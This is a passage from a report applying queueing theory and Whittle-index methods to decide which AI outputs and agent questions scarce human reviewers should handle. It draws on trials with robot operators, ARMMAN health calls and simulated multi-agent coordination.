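The idea of basing admission on queue length goes back to Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969). In this model, customers arrive at random at a single server, each service is worth R, and each customer loses C per unit of time until service ends. Service times are exponential with mean 1/μ. A customer who finds i others there gains R − (i + 1)C/μ on average by joining. Customers who consider only themselves therefore join until the number present reaches Rμ/C, rounded down.

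Suppose class C is the only class and produces 30 outputs an hour. Each review takes two minutes on average and prevents $3 of loss, and waiting costs $0.10 a minute. The table compares the results from Naor's formulas with those from a rule that ignores the queue.

| Rule | Most outputs waiting or under review | Net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each sender decides alone | 15 | $39.40 |
| Best fixed rate, about 22 an hour | No limit | $49.50 |
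| Toll that earns the most revenue | 3 | $58.50 |
| Best limit for everyone together | 5 | $60.00 |

Adjusting to the queue length is worth $10.50 an hour more than using the best fixed rate. Charging senders $2 per review enforces the limit of five outputs. A sender who finds four outputs already there expects to lose $1 by waiting and pays the $2 toll, which together equal the $3 gain from review. A sender who finds five stays away. If one organisation controls all the senders, it can impose the limit directly. An internal office that sets the charge to maximise its own revenue would make the limit too low.

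The senders' own limit is 15 however fast outputs arrive, because each sender waits only for the outputs already in the queue. The best limit falls from eight at 15 arrivals an hour to five at 30 and three at 60, because each admitted output delays those that come later. *Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022) notes that most work on Naor's model assumes known arrival and service rates. A team that planned for 30 outputs an hour and received 60 would let the queue grow too long.

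*On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* extends Naor's queue limit and tolls to other distributions of the time between arrivals. *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* notes that in Naor's model, it makes no difference who leaves when the queue exceeds its limit. The choice does matter for outputs that expire, because dropping one that is about to expire loses less than turning away a new one.

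### Keeping a reviewer free

Even if waiting does no harm, a team may do better by turning work away while a reviewer is free. *The Value of Service Rate Flexibility in an M/M/1 Queue* (2012) explains that when capacity is limited, serving a low-value customer can mean losing a more valuable one who arrives later.

Miller (1969), in *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes*, studied this problem with several servers, no waiting room and a different reward for each class. Iyengar and Sigman (2004), in *Exponential penalty function control of loss networks*, say the solution is to accept each class only if at least a certain number of servers are free. Telephone engineers call this *trunk reservation*.

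Suppose two reviewers check AI actions, and any action that arrives while both are busy goes ahead immediately without review. Four urgent actions and four routine ones arrive each hour. A review takes 15 minutes on average and prevents $40 of loss for an urgent action and $10 for a routine one.

| Rule for routine actions | Urgent reviews per hour | Routine reviews per hour | Loss prevented per hour |
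|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if either reviewer is free | 2.4 | 2.4 | $120 |
| Accept only if both are free | 3.0 | 1.0 | $130 |
| Never accept | 3.2 | 0 | $128 |

Keeping one reviewer free for urgent work is best here, even though that reviewer is sometimes idle while a routine action goes unchecked. If urgent reviews were worth less than about $23, accepting everything would be better. Iyengar and Sigman note that the simple reservation rule is not always optimal when classes have different average service times. A team that reviews both short answers and long code changes would therefore need a more complicated rule.

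BACID never reserves capacity in this way. Its admission threshold is zero when no similar post is waiting, so it always admits the next one. Reserving capacity matters less in Lykouris and Weng's model because the platform chooses which post to review each period and can interrupt an unfinished review without losing anything. Reviewers who have to reread a long code change after an interruption lose time, which strengthens the case for keeping a reviewer free.

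If customers can wait, the best rule sets a queue limit for each class. *Online Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Threshold Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves this for several identical servers with a finite waiting room and equal average service times. A less valuable class has a limit no higher than that of a more valuable one. BACID's limits follow the same pattern on the simulated platform, where its queue can hold six type 2 posts but only two type 1 posts.

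### An index for the queue itself

A Whittle-style index can also depend on queue length. *Dynamic allocation indices for restless projects and queueing admission control* (Niño-Mora, 2002) treats the whole queue as one arm, with the number of customers present as its state. The controller chooses whether to open or shut an entry gate. Each rejected customer incurs a charge, and the index of a queue length is the charge at which admitting and rejecting the next customer are equally good. Under mild conditions, the index rises with queue length, so the best rule is to admit customers until the queue reaches a set limit.

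The charge for leaving an output unreviewed is the loss that a review would have prevented, and the index is the price of adding one more review at the current backlog. Naor's formula gives the index when arrival and review rates are constant. The table uses the same waiting cost and review time as before.

| Outputs waiting or under review | Price at 15 arrivals an hour | Price at 30 | Price at 60 |
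|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $0.85 | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| 4 | $1.61 | $3.00 | $11.40 |
| 7 | $2.80 | $7.20 | $100.40 |

BACID's threshold rises by the same amount with each waiting post. The Whittle-index threshold rises by more with each additional output in the queue, especially when many more outputs are on the way.

Whittle's own definition can rank queue lengths in the wrong order here. It charges for the time the gate is shut rather than for each rejected customer, and the two differ if the arrival rate depends on the queue. In one of Niño-Mora's examples, the arrival rate falls from 1 to 0.5 once a customer is present. Whittle's index for shutting the gate is 0.58 when the queue is empty and 0.49 when one customer is there, so at a charge between these values the rule shuts the gate only when the queue is empty. A review team could have this problem if senders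 send less when they see a long queue, and charging for each rejection avoids it.

Researchers have derived similar indices for more complicated systems. In a later review, Niño-Mora describes an indexable model by Cao and Nyberg in which several classes share a finite waiting room. *Admission control and routing to parallel queues with delayed information* (2008) develops an index rule for several queues whose lengths the decision-maker sees one period late, as might happen with a dashboard that updates only occasionally.

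### What the team must know in advance

| Method | What the price or limit responds to | What the team must know about future arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index with one long-run price | Nothing | Average arrivals of each kind of output |
| Linear program with a price for each period | The forecast and the current outputs | Expected arrivals in each period |
| BACID | Posts of the same type waiting | Nothing |
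| Naor's limit or toll | Outputs waiting or under review | Average arrival rate |
| Capacity reservation | Free reviewers | Arrival rate of each class |
| Niño-Mora's admission index | Outputs waiting or under review | Arrival rate at each queue length |

BACID doesn't use forecasts, which helps when arrivals come in unpredictable bursts, but staffing is usually more predictable because the team has a roster. BACID keeps admitting posts at the usual threshold until the day shift leaves, then raises the threshold only as the queue grows. This does little harm on the simulated platform, because at most eight posts are waiting when the shift leaves. If reviews take an hour and the outputs expire overnight, the team should raise the threshold before the shift ends.

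## How well have index policies allocated human attention?

A search in early December 2026 found no published deployment or trial in which a Whittle index decides which AI outputs people review, though a company could be using one without publishing anything about it. The closest evidence comes from simulated robot operators, field trials with health workers in India, and a simulated programme for patients who stop taking their treatment.

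Some recent work comes close to the missing trial. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies where to spend a fixed budget of human checks when nobody knows how reliable the AI system is on each task. Its bandit algorithm learns where the AI system is unreliable but does not compute a Whittle index. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model a queue in which the threshold for calling a human depends on the backlog and the AI system's current reliability. That threshold follows a price of capacity, much like λ, but the price applies to the whole queue, and individual outputs have no index. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), on AI agents' questions to people, cites Whittle.

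### Operators who help robots

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) models a few operators who supervise many semi-autonomous robots, such as delivery robots in a city. Each robot is an arm of a restless bandit. Its state is the waypoint it has reached on its route and whether it is working or stuck. A working robot can move on without help, but a stuck one stays stuck until an operator helps it. The simulations assign a penalty of 2 for each time step a robot is working and 4 for each step it is stuck, plus 0.75 when an operator helps.

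Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee indexability. These conditions always hold if an operator can drive a stuck robot to the next waypoint as easily as a working one. If the operator can only free the robot, which then continues from the same waypoint, faults must not be too common and rescues must not be too unlikely. Suppose a working robot has a 30% chance per step of reaching the next waypoint, with or without help, and a 30% chance of getting stuck when alone. With a discount factor of 0.95, the paper's formula guarantees indexability if an operator has at least a 20% chance per step of freeing a stuck robot. (The paper prints 14.6%, which does not match its formula for these numbers.)

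The conditions are stricter than necessary. Of 1,000 random cases with a discount factor of 0.99, 940 were indexable, but only 452 met the conditions. The 60 that were not indexable are still a far higher share than Gast and colleagues found among random arms. Robots, like the contract in the earlier example, follow a fixed sequence of steps, so a team whose outputs pass through stages has more reason to test for indexability.

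With up to four robots and two operators, Dahiya and colleagues could compute the optimum, and the index policy cost at most about 13% more. In larger simulations they compared it with three simpler kinds of rule:

- Help a stuck robot chosen at random.
- Look one or two steps ahead, and assume that nobody helps any robot after that.
- Rank robots by the benefit of help now, and assume that help later is free.

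The index policy had the lowest average cost, followed by the benefit ranking, the look-ahead rules and the random choice. The paper plots the differences but doesn't give their sizes. The order still supports the earlier argument about the help-page answer. The look-ahead rules make the same mistake as the $84 score, treating a review now as the only chance, and the benefit ranking makes the opposite mistake. The index avoids both mistakes by including a charge for later help.

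This problem resembles AI review in that operators are scarce, robots change state while they wait, and robots can join or leave without anyone recomputing the other indices. An AI agent that pauses until somebody approves its next step is much like a stuck robot. But the system can see which robots are stuck, while a wrong AI answer often looks like a right one. The operators were also simulated, all equally good and never tired, and the planner knew their success rates.

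### Health workers who phone new mothers

The largest field tests come from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages with health information to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them each week.

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, treated each woman as an arm with two states, engaged and not engaged. A woman was engaged if she had listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in the past week. They used the records of 4,238 earlier participants to estimate how a call would change her chances of listening. Few of those participants had received enough calls for individual estimates, so Mate and colleagues pooled them into 40 groups with similar behaviour.

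They then divided 23,003 women at random into three groups of almost equal size. For seven weeks from April 2021, health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week in one group, chosen by Whittle index. They phoned the same number in a second group in order of enrolment, a method called *round robin*. The third group received no such calls. The outcome was engagement drops, meaning how many fewer women were engaged each week than at the start, added up over the weeks.

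The group without calls had 1,944 engagement drops. Calls chosen by index prevented 622 of them (32.0%), and round-robin calls, made in order of enrolment, prevented 101 (5.2%). An index call therefore gained about 0.4 weeks of engagement on average, compared with 0.06 weeks for a round-robin call.

The difference between the index group and the group without calls was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044), but that difference combines the effect of phoning women with the effect of choosing them well. Only the comparison with round robin isolates the effect of the ranking. The index group had 28.3% fewer drops than the round-robin group (p = 0.098), so the evidence for the ranking is weaker.

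Round robin is also a weak baseline. In the first week, all the index group's calls went to women who were not engaged, compared with 64% under round robin. Simply calling women who had stopped listening might have achieved part of the gain, but the study did not test this.

### Mixed results in later trials

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports two follow-up tests with ARMMAN. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that compared two ways of estimating the index.

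| Test | Women | Calls per week in each called group | Drops prevented, relative to no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 23,003 | 225 | 32% |
| January 2022 | 44,000 | 250 | Not significant |
| May 2022 | 15,000 | 175 | Not significant |
| Later trial, standard training | 9,000 in total | 300 | 10% |
| Later trial, decision-focused training | (same trial) | 300 | 31% |

The predicted transition probabilities were more accurate in May 2022 than in April 2021, so poor predictions of them do not explain the pattern. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* instead examines the ranking. For the 200 women with the highest predicted indices, it measures the distance between each woman's predicted rank and the rank her later behaviour implied, divided by the total number of women. The average was 0.436 in April 2021, 0.495 in January 2022 and 0.486 in May 2022. A random ranking would score just under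 0.5, so by this measure the choices in 2022 were hardly better than random. The measure is rough, because more than 80% of the women never received a call and the paper used similar women to infer how they would have responded to one.

The later trial tried to correct this weakness. It compared three groups of 3,000 women, one of which received no calls. In the second group, the index came from a model trained in the standard way, to predict changes of state as accurately as possible. In the third, it came from *decision-focused learning*, which adjusts the model to raise the engagement that its ranking would have produced on past data. The standard index prevented 181 drops over the study, and the decision-focused index prevented 560. No group received calls in an order set by a simple rule, so the trial shows the value of better training but not how much either index gains over such a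 rule.

In AI review, a well-calibrated error model can still produce a poor review list. A team should therefore check the top-ranked outputs, where reviewers spend their time, as well as the model's average accuracy. It should also compare the index with the team's current rule for choosing outputs, using the same number of reviews for each, as Mate and colleagues did when they compared their index with round robin.

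ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. A further study of 34,453 women looked at health behaviour as well as listening. Interviewers completed 1,554 interviews to compare women who had received calls with similar women in a control group, whom the system would have selected but who were not called. About 31% of the women who had received calls were still taking calcium pills after the birth, compared with 24% of the control group (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.098). These results suggest that the calls did some good, but they don't test the ranking, because the system would have selected both groups.

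ARMMAN's problem resembles AI review in that there are too few people and arms change while nobody attends to them. But ARMMAN can learn every woman's state each week from phone records it already collects, while an AI review team often learns that an output is wrong only by reviewing it. Women stay in the programme for months, so a call a week late can still help, whereas many AI outputs expire within hours. ARMMAN also makes its calls in weekly batches of a fixed size, so an extra call uses up a slot but doesn't make a queue of other women wait longer.

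### Single reviews and specialist reviewers

*Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts ARMMAN's enrolment at 200,000 women at any one time, with staff for 1,000 calls a week. At that scale, each woman receives at most one call, just as most outputs receive at most one review. The ordinary index assumes that an arm can be served again. In a simulation of 200 patients over ten periods, with ten interventions per period and at most one per patient, that index achieved only 46% of the optimum, while a rule based on linear programming achieved 76%.

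Xiong and colleagues build a better rule by adding a second copy of every state for arms that have already been served. A review team's model also needs to track whether an output has already been reviewed. The index for the machine listing already accounts for this, because its model ends after one review. An index designed for repeated reviews of the same output could schedule the only review at the wrong time.

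All these tests also treat the staff as interchangeable. In *Fairness for Workers Who Pull the Arms*, Biswas, Killian and colleagues (2023) instead compute a separate index for each pair of worker and arm. If two workers are equally effective but one costs twice as much, the more expensive worker's index is half as high. A reviewer who needs twice as long to find the same errors would likewise have an index half as high.

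Computing a separate index for each worker fails when a job needs two specialists. In one example, a ranger must clear brush from part of a national park before another ranger can find the poachers' snares. Clearing brush earns no reward by itself, so the first ranger's index is zero and the work never starts. Biswas and colleagues therefore adjust each worker's index to include what the other workers could do later. A code change that needs a test engineer and then a security expert would need the same adjustment.

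### Patients whose state is hidden

In Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026), staff learn whether a patient is still following a treatment only by contacting them. The patient's state in the model is therefore the probability that they have lapsed, which rises with time since the last contact. Contact brings the patient back to treatment, but they can lapse again.

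Suppose that in each period patient A has a 5% chance of lapsing, patient B has a 35% chance, and either has a 1% chance of recovering without help. Staff last contacted A seven periods ago and B one period ago, so the probability of having lapsed is now 29% for A and 35% for B. Under a rule that counts only the immediate gain, staff would contact B again. The paper's formula for the long-run average gives A the higher index, 1.10 compared with 0.35 for B, because the effect of contacting A lasts much longer.

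Niño-Mora and Pellitero García tested the index on 1,560 synthetic cases with 100 to 1,000 patients and enough staff to contact 5%, 10% or 20% of them per period. The table gives averages, and its last three columns show how far each rule fell short of an upper bound on what any rule could achieve.

| Patients | Gain of index over short-sighted rule | Index | Round robin | Short-sighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
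| Two types | 12.4% | 0.40% | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| Three types | 14.6% | 0.43% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| Varied individuals | 9.7% | 0.39% | 4.9% | 9.1% |

The index was close to the best possible rule, but its 10 to 15% gain over the short-sighted rule is partly due to that rule being a weak baseline. Round robin also beat the short-sighted rule, and the index outperformed round robin by only about 3 to 5%. The index's average gain over the short-sighted rule was larger when staff time was scarcer. It was 13 to 21% when staff could contact 5% of patients, and about 5 to 6% when they could contact 20%. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) reports simulations in which the index clearly beat a short-sighted rule in some cases and performed similarly in others, where the choice with the best immediate reward was usually also the best in the long run.

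This model resembles AI review more closely than the robot and ARMMAN models do, because a patient's state is hidden, just as an output's correctness is uncertain until somebody checks it. But patients need repeated contact, while a corrected output usually stays correct. The simulated planner also knew every patient's lapse and recovery rates. Based on the ARMMAN trials, learning those rates appears to be the hardest part in practice.

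Niño-Mora and Pellitero García also tested a cut-off rule, which sets a single value on staff time and contacts only patients for whom the benefit exceeds that value, even if some staff are then idle. Its reward was 0.9 to 1.6% lower than the Whittle ranking's. When they made the rule fill every slot, it did as well as the ranking. An unused slot is wasted in this model, which favours a ranking over a threshold. In a running review queue, however, spare time shortens the wait for other outputs, as in the three-class example.

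## Can each output be scored separately when all share one reviewer?

A Whittle index scores each output independently of the rest of the queue, and the example of the factory with one mill and one press showed that the resulting ranking can be wrong. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score computed one item at a time can rank every queue correctly in a related problem, where several AI agents have questions for one person.

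### Several agents and one person

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of the people who use Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing coding and other work to AI agents, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Two of those agents may need the same person at the same moment. In an example from Wang, Liu and Wang, one coding agent needs someone to specify which time zone defines a business day, and another needs someone to specify whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

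In their model, each agent has one task, and each task lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, and keep searching or working while it waits. The person is available in any period with probability a and then answers at most one question. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws its question. A central controller makes these decisions for all the agents and tries to minimise the total of four costs:

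- w for each period in which a task is unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for each question sent, because it interrupts the person
- η for each answer, because it takes the person's time

The information is in the records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information at all, so after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

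q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success and the second a 21% chance.

Suppose an agent has no other work left, has already sent its question, and finds the person away. Another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

because a success saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. Take w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1, a = 0.5, and a single search with a 50% chance of success. An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one period of other work should ask at once, because the person may answer while the agent works. The chance that the person has to answer rises to 75%. A score can allow for this, since it concerns only the agent's own task.

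### How a third question reverses the order

The proof uses an example with three tasks. The person is available in every period, no agent has other work, and one search is enough to determine whether the records contain the information. A search costs 0.01, and a question and its answer together cost 0.10.

| Task | Cost per period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
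| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The next table gives the lowest expected total cost for each choice of first answer.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first | Answer nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – | 7.260 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 | 8.935 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A while B searches. The first period costs 5 in delay, 0.10 for A's question and 0.01 for B's search. B's search fails nine times in ten, and each failure adds 1.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the person answers B while A searches, the first period costs the same, but A's search fails one time in four and each failure adds 4.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135.

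Task C can get its information only from the person. A and B are both more urgent than C, so if the person answers one of them first and the other's search fails, C waits an extra period, which adds 0.5 to the cost. The probability of this wait is 0.9 if the person answers A first and 0.25 if the person answers B first, so it adds 0.45 to the expected cost of starting with A and 0.125 to that of starting with B. The difference of 0.325 outweighs A's earlier lead of 0.035, so B should now go first.

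Tasks A and B don't change between the two rows. Any score that depends only on the task therefore ranks them in the same order both times, so it must be wrong in one row.

### The assumption that fails

The example satisfies the bandit model's independence assumption, because the three tasks affect one another only by competing for the person, and a search on one task reveals nothing about the others. Dahiya and colleagues assume the same of their robots, and *Restless Bandits with Many Arms* (2021) assumes it for restless bandits in general.

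The constant charge in Whittle's relaxation fails here, as it did for the greedy and reliable patients, because the right charge for the second period depends on who is waiting. The charge for a second answer to A or B should be zero when only they are waiting, since it displaces nothing, and 0.5 when C is there too, since it keeps C waiting. Letting A search instead of B makes that second answer 65 percentage points less likely to be needed, so B should go first if the second-period charge is above 0.035 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.05.

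With a constant charge λ per answer, Whittle's method ranks these tasks C, B, A. Task A is worth answering now at charges up to about 1.25. Above that, A does better to search, since it will probably avoid the charge altogether. The limit for B is 9. C will incur the charge eventually, so waiting never helps it, and its index is infinite. Starting with the highest-index task gives a cost 0.6% above the optimum with two tasks and 6.8% above it with three, even if the controller makes every later decision correctly.

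The difficulty arises because some tasks may stop needing the person. If no search can succeed and no agent has other work, w works as a separate score, because answering the tasks in descending order of w is optimal however many there are.

Reversals also seem to be rare. Wang, Liu and Wang drew 4,000 random sets of three tasks like those in the example. They kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks was strictly better to answer before the other, both with and without the third task. Adding the third task reversed that preference in 80 sets (2.0%). In 32 of them (0.8% of all the sets), the person's best first step was then to answer the newly preferred task. In the other 48, it was to answer the third task or no task.

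These figures come from the smallest sets in which a reversal can happen, so they may not hold for a queue of dozens. They also count all reversals equally, regardless of how much loss each one causes. In the example, answering A first after C has joined leads to a 3.9% greater loss than answering B first.

### A price for each pair of tasks

To choose the best first answer, the controller has to know what each possible next situation would cost. Exact calculation is practical only for a few tasks, so Wang, Liu and Wang estimate these costs from smaller problems. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i if it has the person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one person. The *pairwise price of attention* is the extra cost of sharing:

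Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

In the simplest case, neither agent has other work, and only the person can supply the information. One of the two tasks then has to wait an extra 1/a periods on average. It should be the less urgent one, so

Δᵢⱼ = min(wᵢ, wⱼ)/a.

If the tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 and the reviewer is available half the time, the pairwise price is 2. The price is lower if the agents have other work to do while they wait, because the reviewer may answer both questions before either agent needs the answer. The pairwise price applies to two particular tasks, whereas the congestion cost of a running queue is an average over the outputs that may arrive.

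The estimated cost of a whole set is the sum of every Vᵢ and every Δᵢⱼ. The *Pairwise Coordination Policy*, or PCP, uses this estimate in each period:

1. It lists the possible plans. A plan specifies which question to send, which one the person answers, and which agents search.
2. For each plan, it adds the immediate cost to the expected value of the estimate in the next period.
3. It carries out the cheapest plan, observes the result and starts again.

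With many tasks, the software tries only some of the plans. A decision for 48 tasks takes 44 milliseconds on a laptop.

The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack their information. In the three-task example, at most two are left after the first answer, so PCP solves it correctly. Once no search can succeed, PCP's cost is at most twice the optimum. Wang, Liu and Wang have no such guarantee while searches can still succeed, but they can check individual cases.

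Comparing questions only in pairs can also hide a shortage of the reviewer's time. Suppose 12 agents each have nine periods of other work and one question that only the reviewer, who is always available, can answer. Any two questions fit into nine periods, so every pairwise price is zero at first, even though 12 questions need 12 periods. PCP therefore rates answering now and answering later equally. If it breaks ties by postponing, its cost is 43% above the optimum. Wang, Liu and Wang break ties in favour of answering, which is optimal here.

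### The cost of ignoring the other agents

The main test used 864 sets of three or four tasks, small enough to compute the optimum. It compared PCP with three simple rules and with a *singleton policy*, which is PCP with every pairwise price set to zero.

| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Singleton policy | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Never search, ask about the most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
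| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Never search, ask in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

The singleton policy performs worse mainly because its agents search too little. In sets of four tasks with no other work and a search cost of 1.5, they searched 1.5 times on average, compared with 2.7 times under both PCP and the optimal policy. The singleton policy doesn't account for the fact that a successful search also shortens the wait for the other agents.

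The singleton policy is not a Whittle policy, so its 1.24% gap does not measure the loss from using the index. It charges only the fixed costs κ and η, whereas a Whittle policy would charge each task λ for the person's time, which would also encourage agents to search. A well-chosen λ might recover much of the gap, because the singleton policy's mistake is mostly in how often it uses the person, and much less in whom it answers first. This is a guess, because the benchmark did not include a Whittle policy.

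The loss from ignoring the other agents grows with their number. In simulations of 56 further sets, PCP saved an average of 2.3% relative to the singleton policy with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. The optimum for such large sets is unknown.

PCP also needs reasonable estimates of p, α and a. On 144 of the four-task sets, its average gap was 0.10% with correct inputs. When the estimate of the person's availability was 0.2 too low, the average gap rose to 0.74%, and the worst was 10.3%. The singleton policy did better with the same wrong input, averaging a gap of 0.53%, because it asks too readily, which partly offsets the low estimate.

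### A test with working agents

Wang, Liu and Wang then ran the policies with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each of four agents had to choose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery deadline, but was not told the deadline. A search gave the agent six documents, which included the real deadline only if the search succeeded. A script simulated the person. The agents made no mistakes in reading the documents, calculating costs or choosing suppliers, so any difference in cost came from the coordination.

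| Person available | Cost of a search | PCP's average cost | Singleton policy's average cost | PCP's average saving | Saving predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 11.2% | 9.4% |

Sharing mattered only when the person was scarce and searches were costly. A first search had a 24% chance of success. If we ignore the agents' other work, success saves a single agent an answer worth 0.5 and a four-period wait worth 4, so the search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08. This is less than its cost of 1.5, and the singleton policy never searched. With three other agents waiting, success can also remove three pairwise prices of 4 each, which raises the search's value to as much as 0.24 × 16.5 = 3.96. PCP searched 3.6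 times per set and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

Each row covers only ten sets of tasks, and the 11.2% saving has a standard deviation of 27.2%. The model's predicted saving of 9.4% is better evidence of a real effect than the ten sets alone. The small savings in the two rows with cheap searches are probably mostly due to chance.

### Outputs that expire

In the model, the person's answers are always correct and no new tasks arrive, whereas a real reviewer may miss an error and a review queue keeps receiving outputs. In a busy queue, another output can nearly always use the reviewer's next free minute, so the value of that minute rarely drops to zero. One more output would then change that value less than task C did. The example is probably a better guide to a small team with a short queue, or to the last hour of a shift.

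Outputs can also stop needing a reviewer, most obviously by expiring. In *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System with Insights on Patient Triage*, Argon, Ziya and Righter (2007) study this case for a fixed set of jobs and a single server, such as an operating room after a disaster. Jobs can expire while they wait but not during service, and the aim is to start as many as possible in time. If the jobs that expire soonest are also the quickest to serve, they should always go first. If they take longer, the best order can depend on how many jobs of each type are waiting.

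Suppose all outputs are equally valuable, but an urgent one takes 30 minutes to review on average and expires after 15, while a routine one takes 10 minutes and expires after an hour. The table applies Argon and colleagues' equations to one urgent output and a varying number of routine ones.

| Routine outputs waiting | Reviews started in time if the urgent output goes first | Reviews started in time if a routine output goes first |
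|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 3.47 |

A second routine output is enough to reverse the best order. The Whittle index here is the number of reviews per hour, 2 for the urgent output and 6 for a routine one, so it always puts routine outputs first, which is wrong in the top row. The cμ rule multiplies reviews per hour by the expiry rate. This gives 8 for the urgent output and 6 for a routine one, so the rule always puts the urgent output first, which is wrong in the other two rows.

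Argon and colleagues compared this fixed cμ score with a rule that depends on how many jobs are waiting. For each type, the rule estimates how many of the other waiting jobs would expire while the server handles one job of that type, and it chooses the type with the lower estimate. Each row of the next table covers 5,000 random cases with up to 100 jobs of each type, in which the urgent jobs take longer. The server finishes between 0.5 and 2 jobs per unit of time.

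| Expiry rate per unit of time | Average shortfall of the fixed score | Average shortfall of the rule that counts the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 7.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.43% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.58% | 2.2% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.34% |

Counting the queue helps most when jobs expire about as fast as the server can handle them, or faster. When they expire slowly, the fixed score is better. Jacobson, Argon and Ziya (2012), in *Priority Assignment in Emergency Response*, reached a similar conclusion about disaster triage, where existing protocols set each patient's priority by injuries alone. Simple rules that moved less urgent patients ahead when there were many patients performed well, especially when time was short.

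Argon and colleagues also tested a version with two fixed limits, so a team would not need to solve a new problem for every queue. This version puts urgent jobs first only while the number of each type is at or below its limit, and it did about as well as the rule that counts expected expiries. With the review times and expiry rates above, both limits are one output, so an urgent output goes ahead of a routine one only when one of each is waiting.

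## What if the threshold changes the reviewers and their workload?

The rules so far assume that the threshold doesn't affect a reviewer's speed or accuracy. But a lower threshold sends reviewers more work, which may make them tire, hurry or come to expect that nothing is wrong. The threshold can also create more work later, because a missed error may need repair and a rejected output may need a second attempt. Both effects change how much benefit a review must bring to justify the reviewer's time.

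### Hurry, tiredness and rare errors

The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted, and the time falls by about half between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. After adjusting for experience, they found that grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The extra patents were probably weaker, since the inventors had less success with the European and Japanese patent offices.

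Examiners must grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it, so they are more likely to approve one when rushed. Reviewers of AI outputs are in a similar position if they can approve with one click but have to explain a rejection.

The published percentages imply that examiners rejected about 33 of every 100 applications before the cut in time and between 14 and 23 of every 100 afterwards. But they handled twice as many applications after the cut, so they made 28 to 46 rejections in the time that used to produce 33. Shorter reviews raise the share of applications granted, but they don't clearly reduce the number of rejections per hour of examiner time.

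There is less evidence on tiredness. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which radiologists' rate of correct decisions to call patients back fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), software developers report that the size and number of AI-written changes strain their attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews, though these are impressions rather than measurements.

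People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did no better than novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

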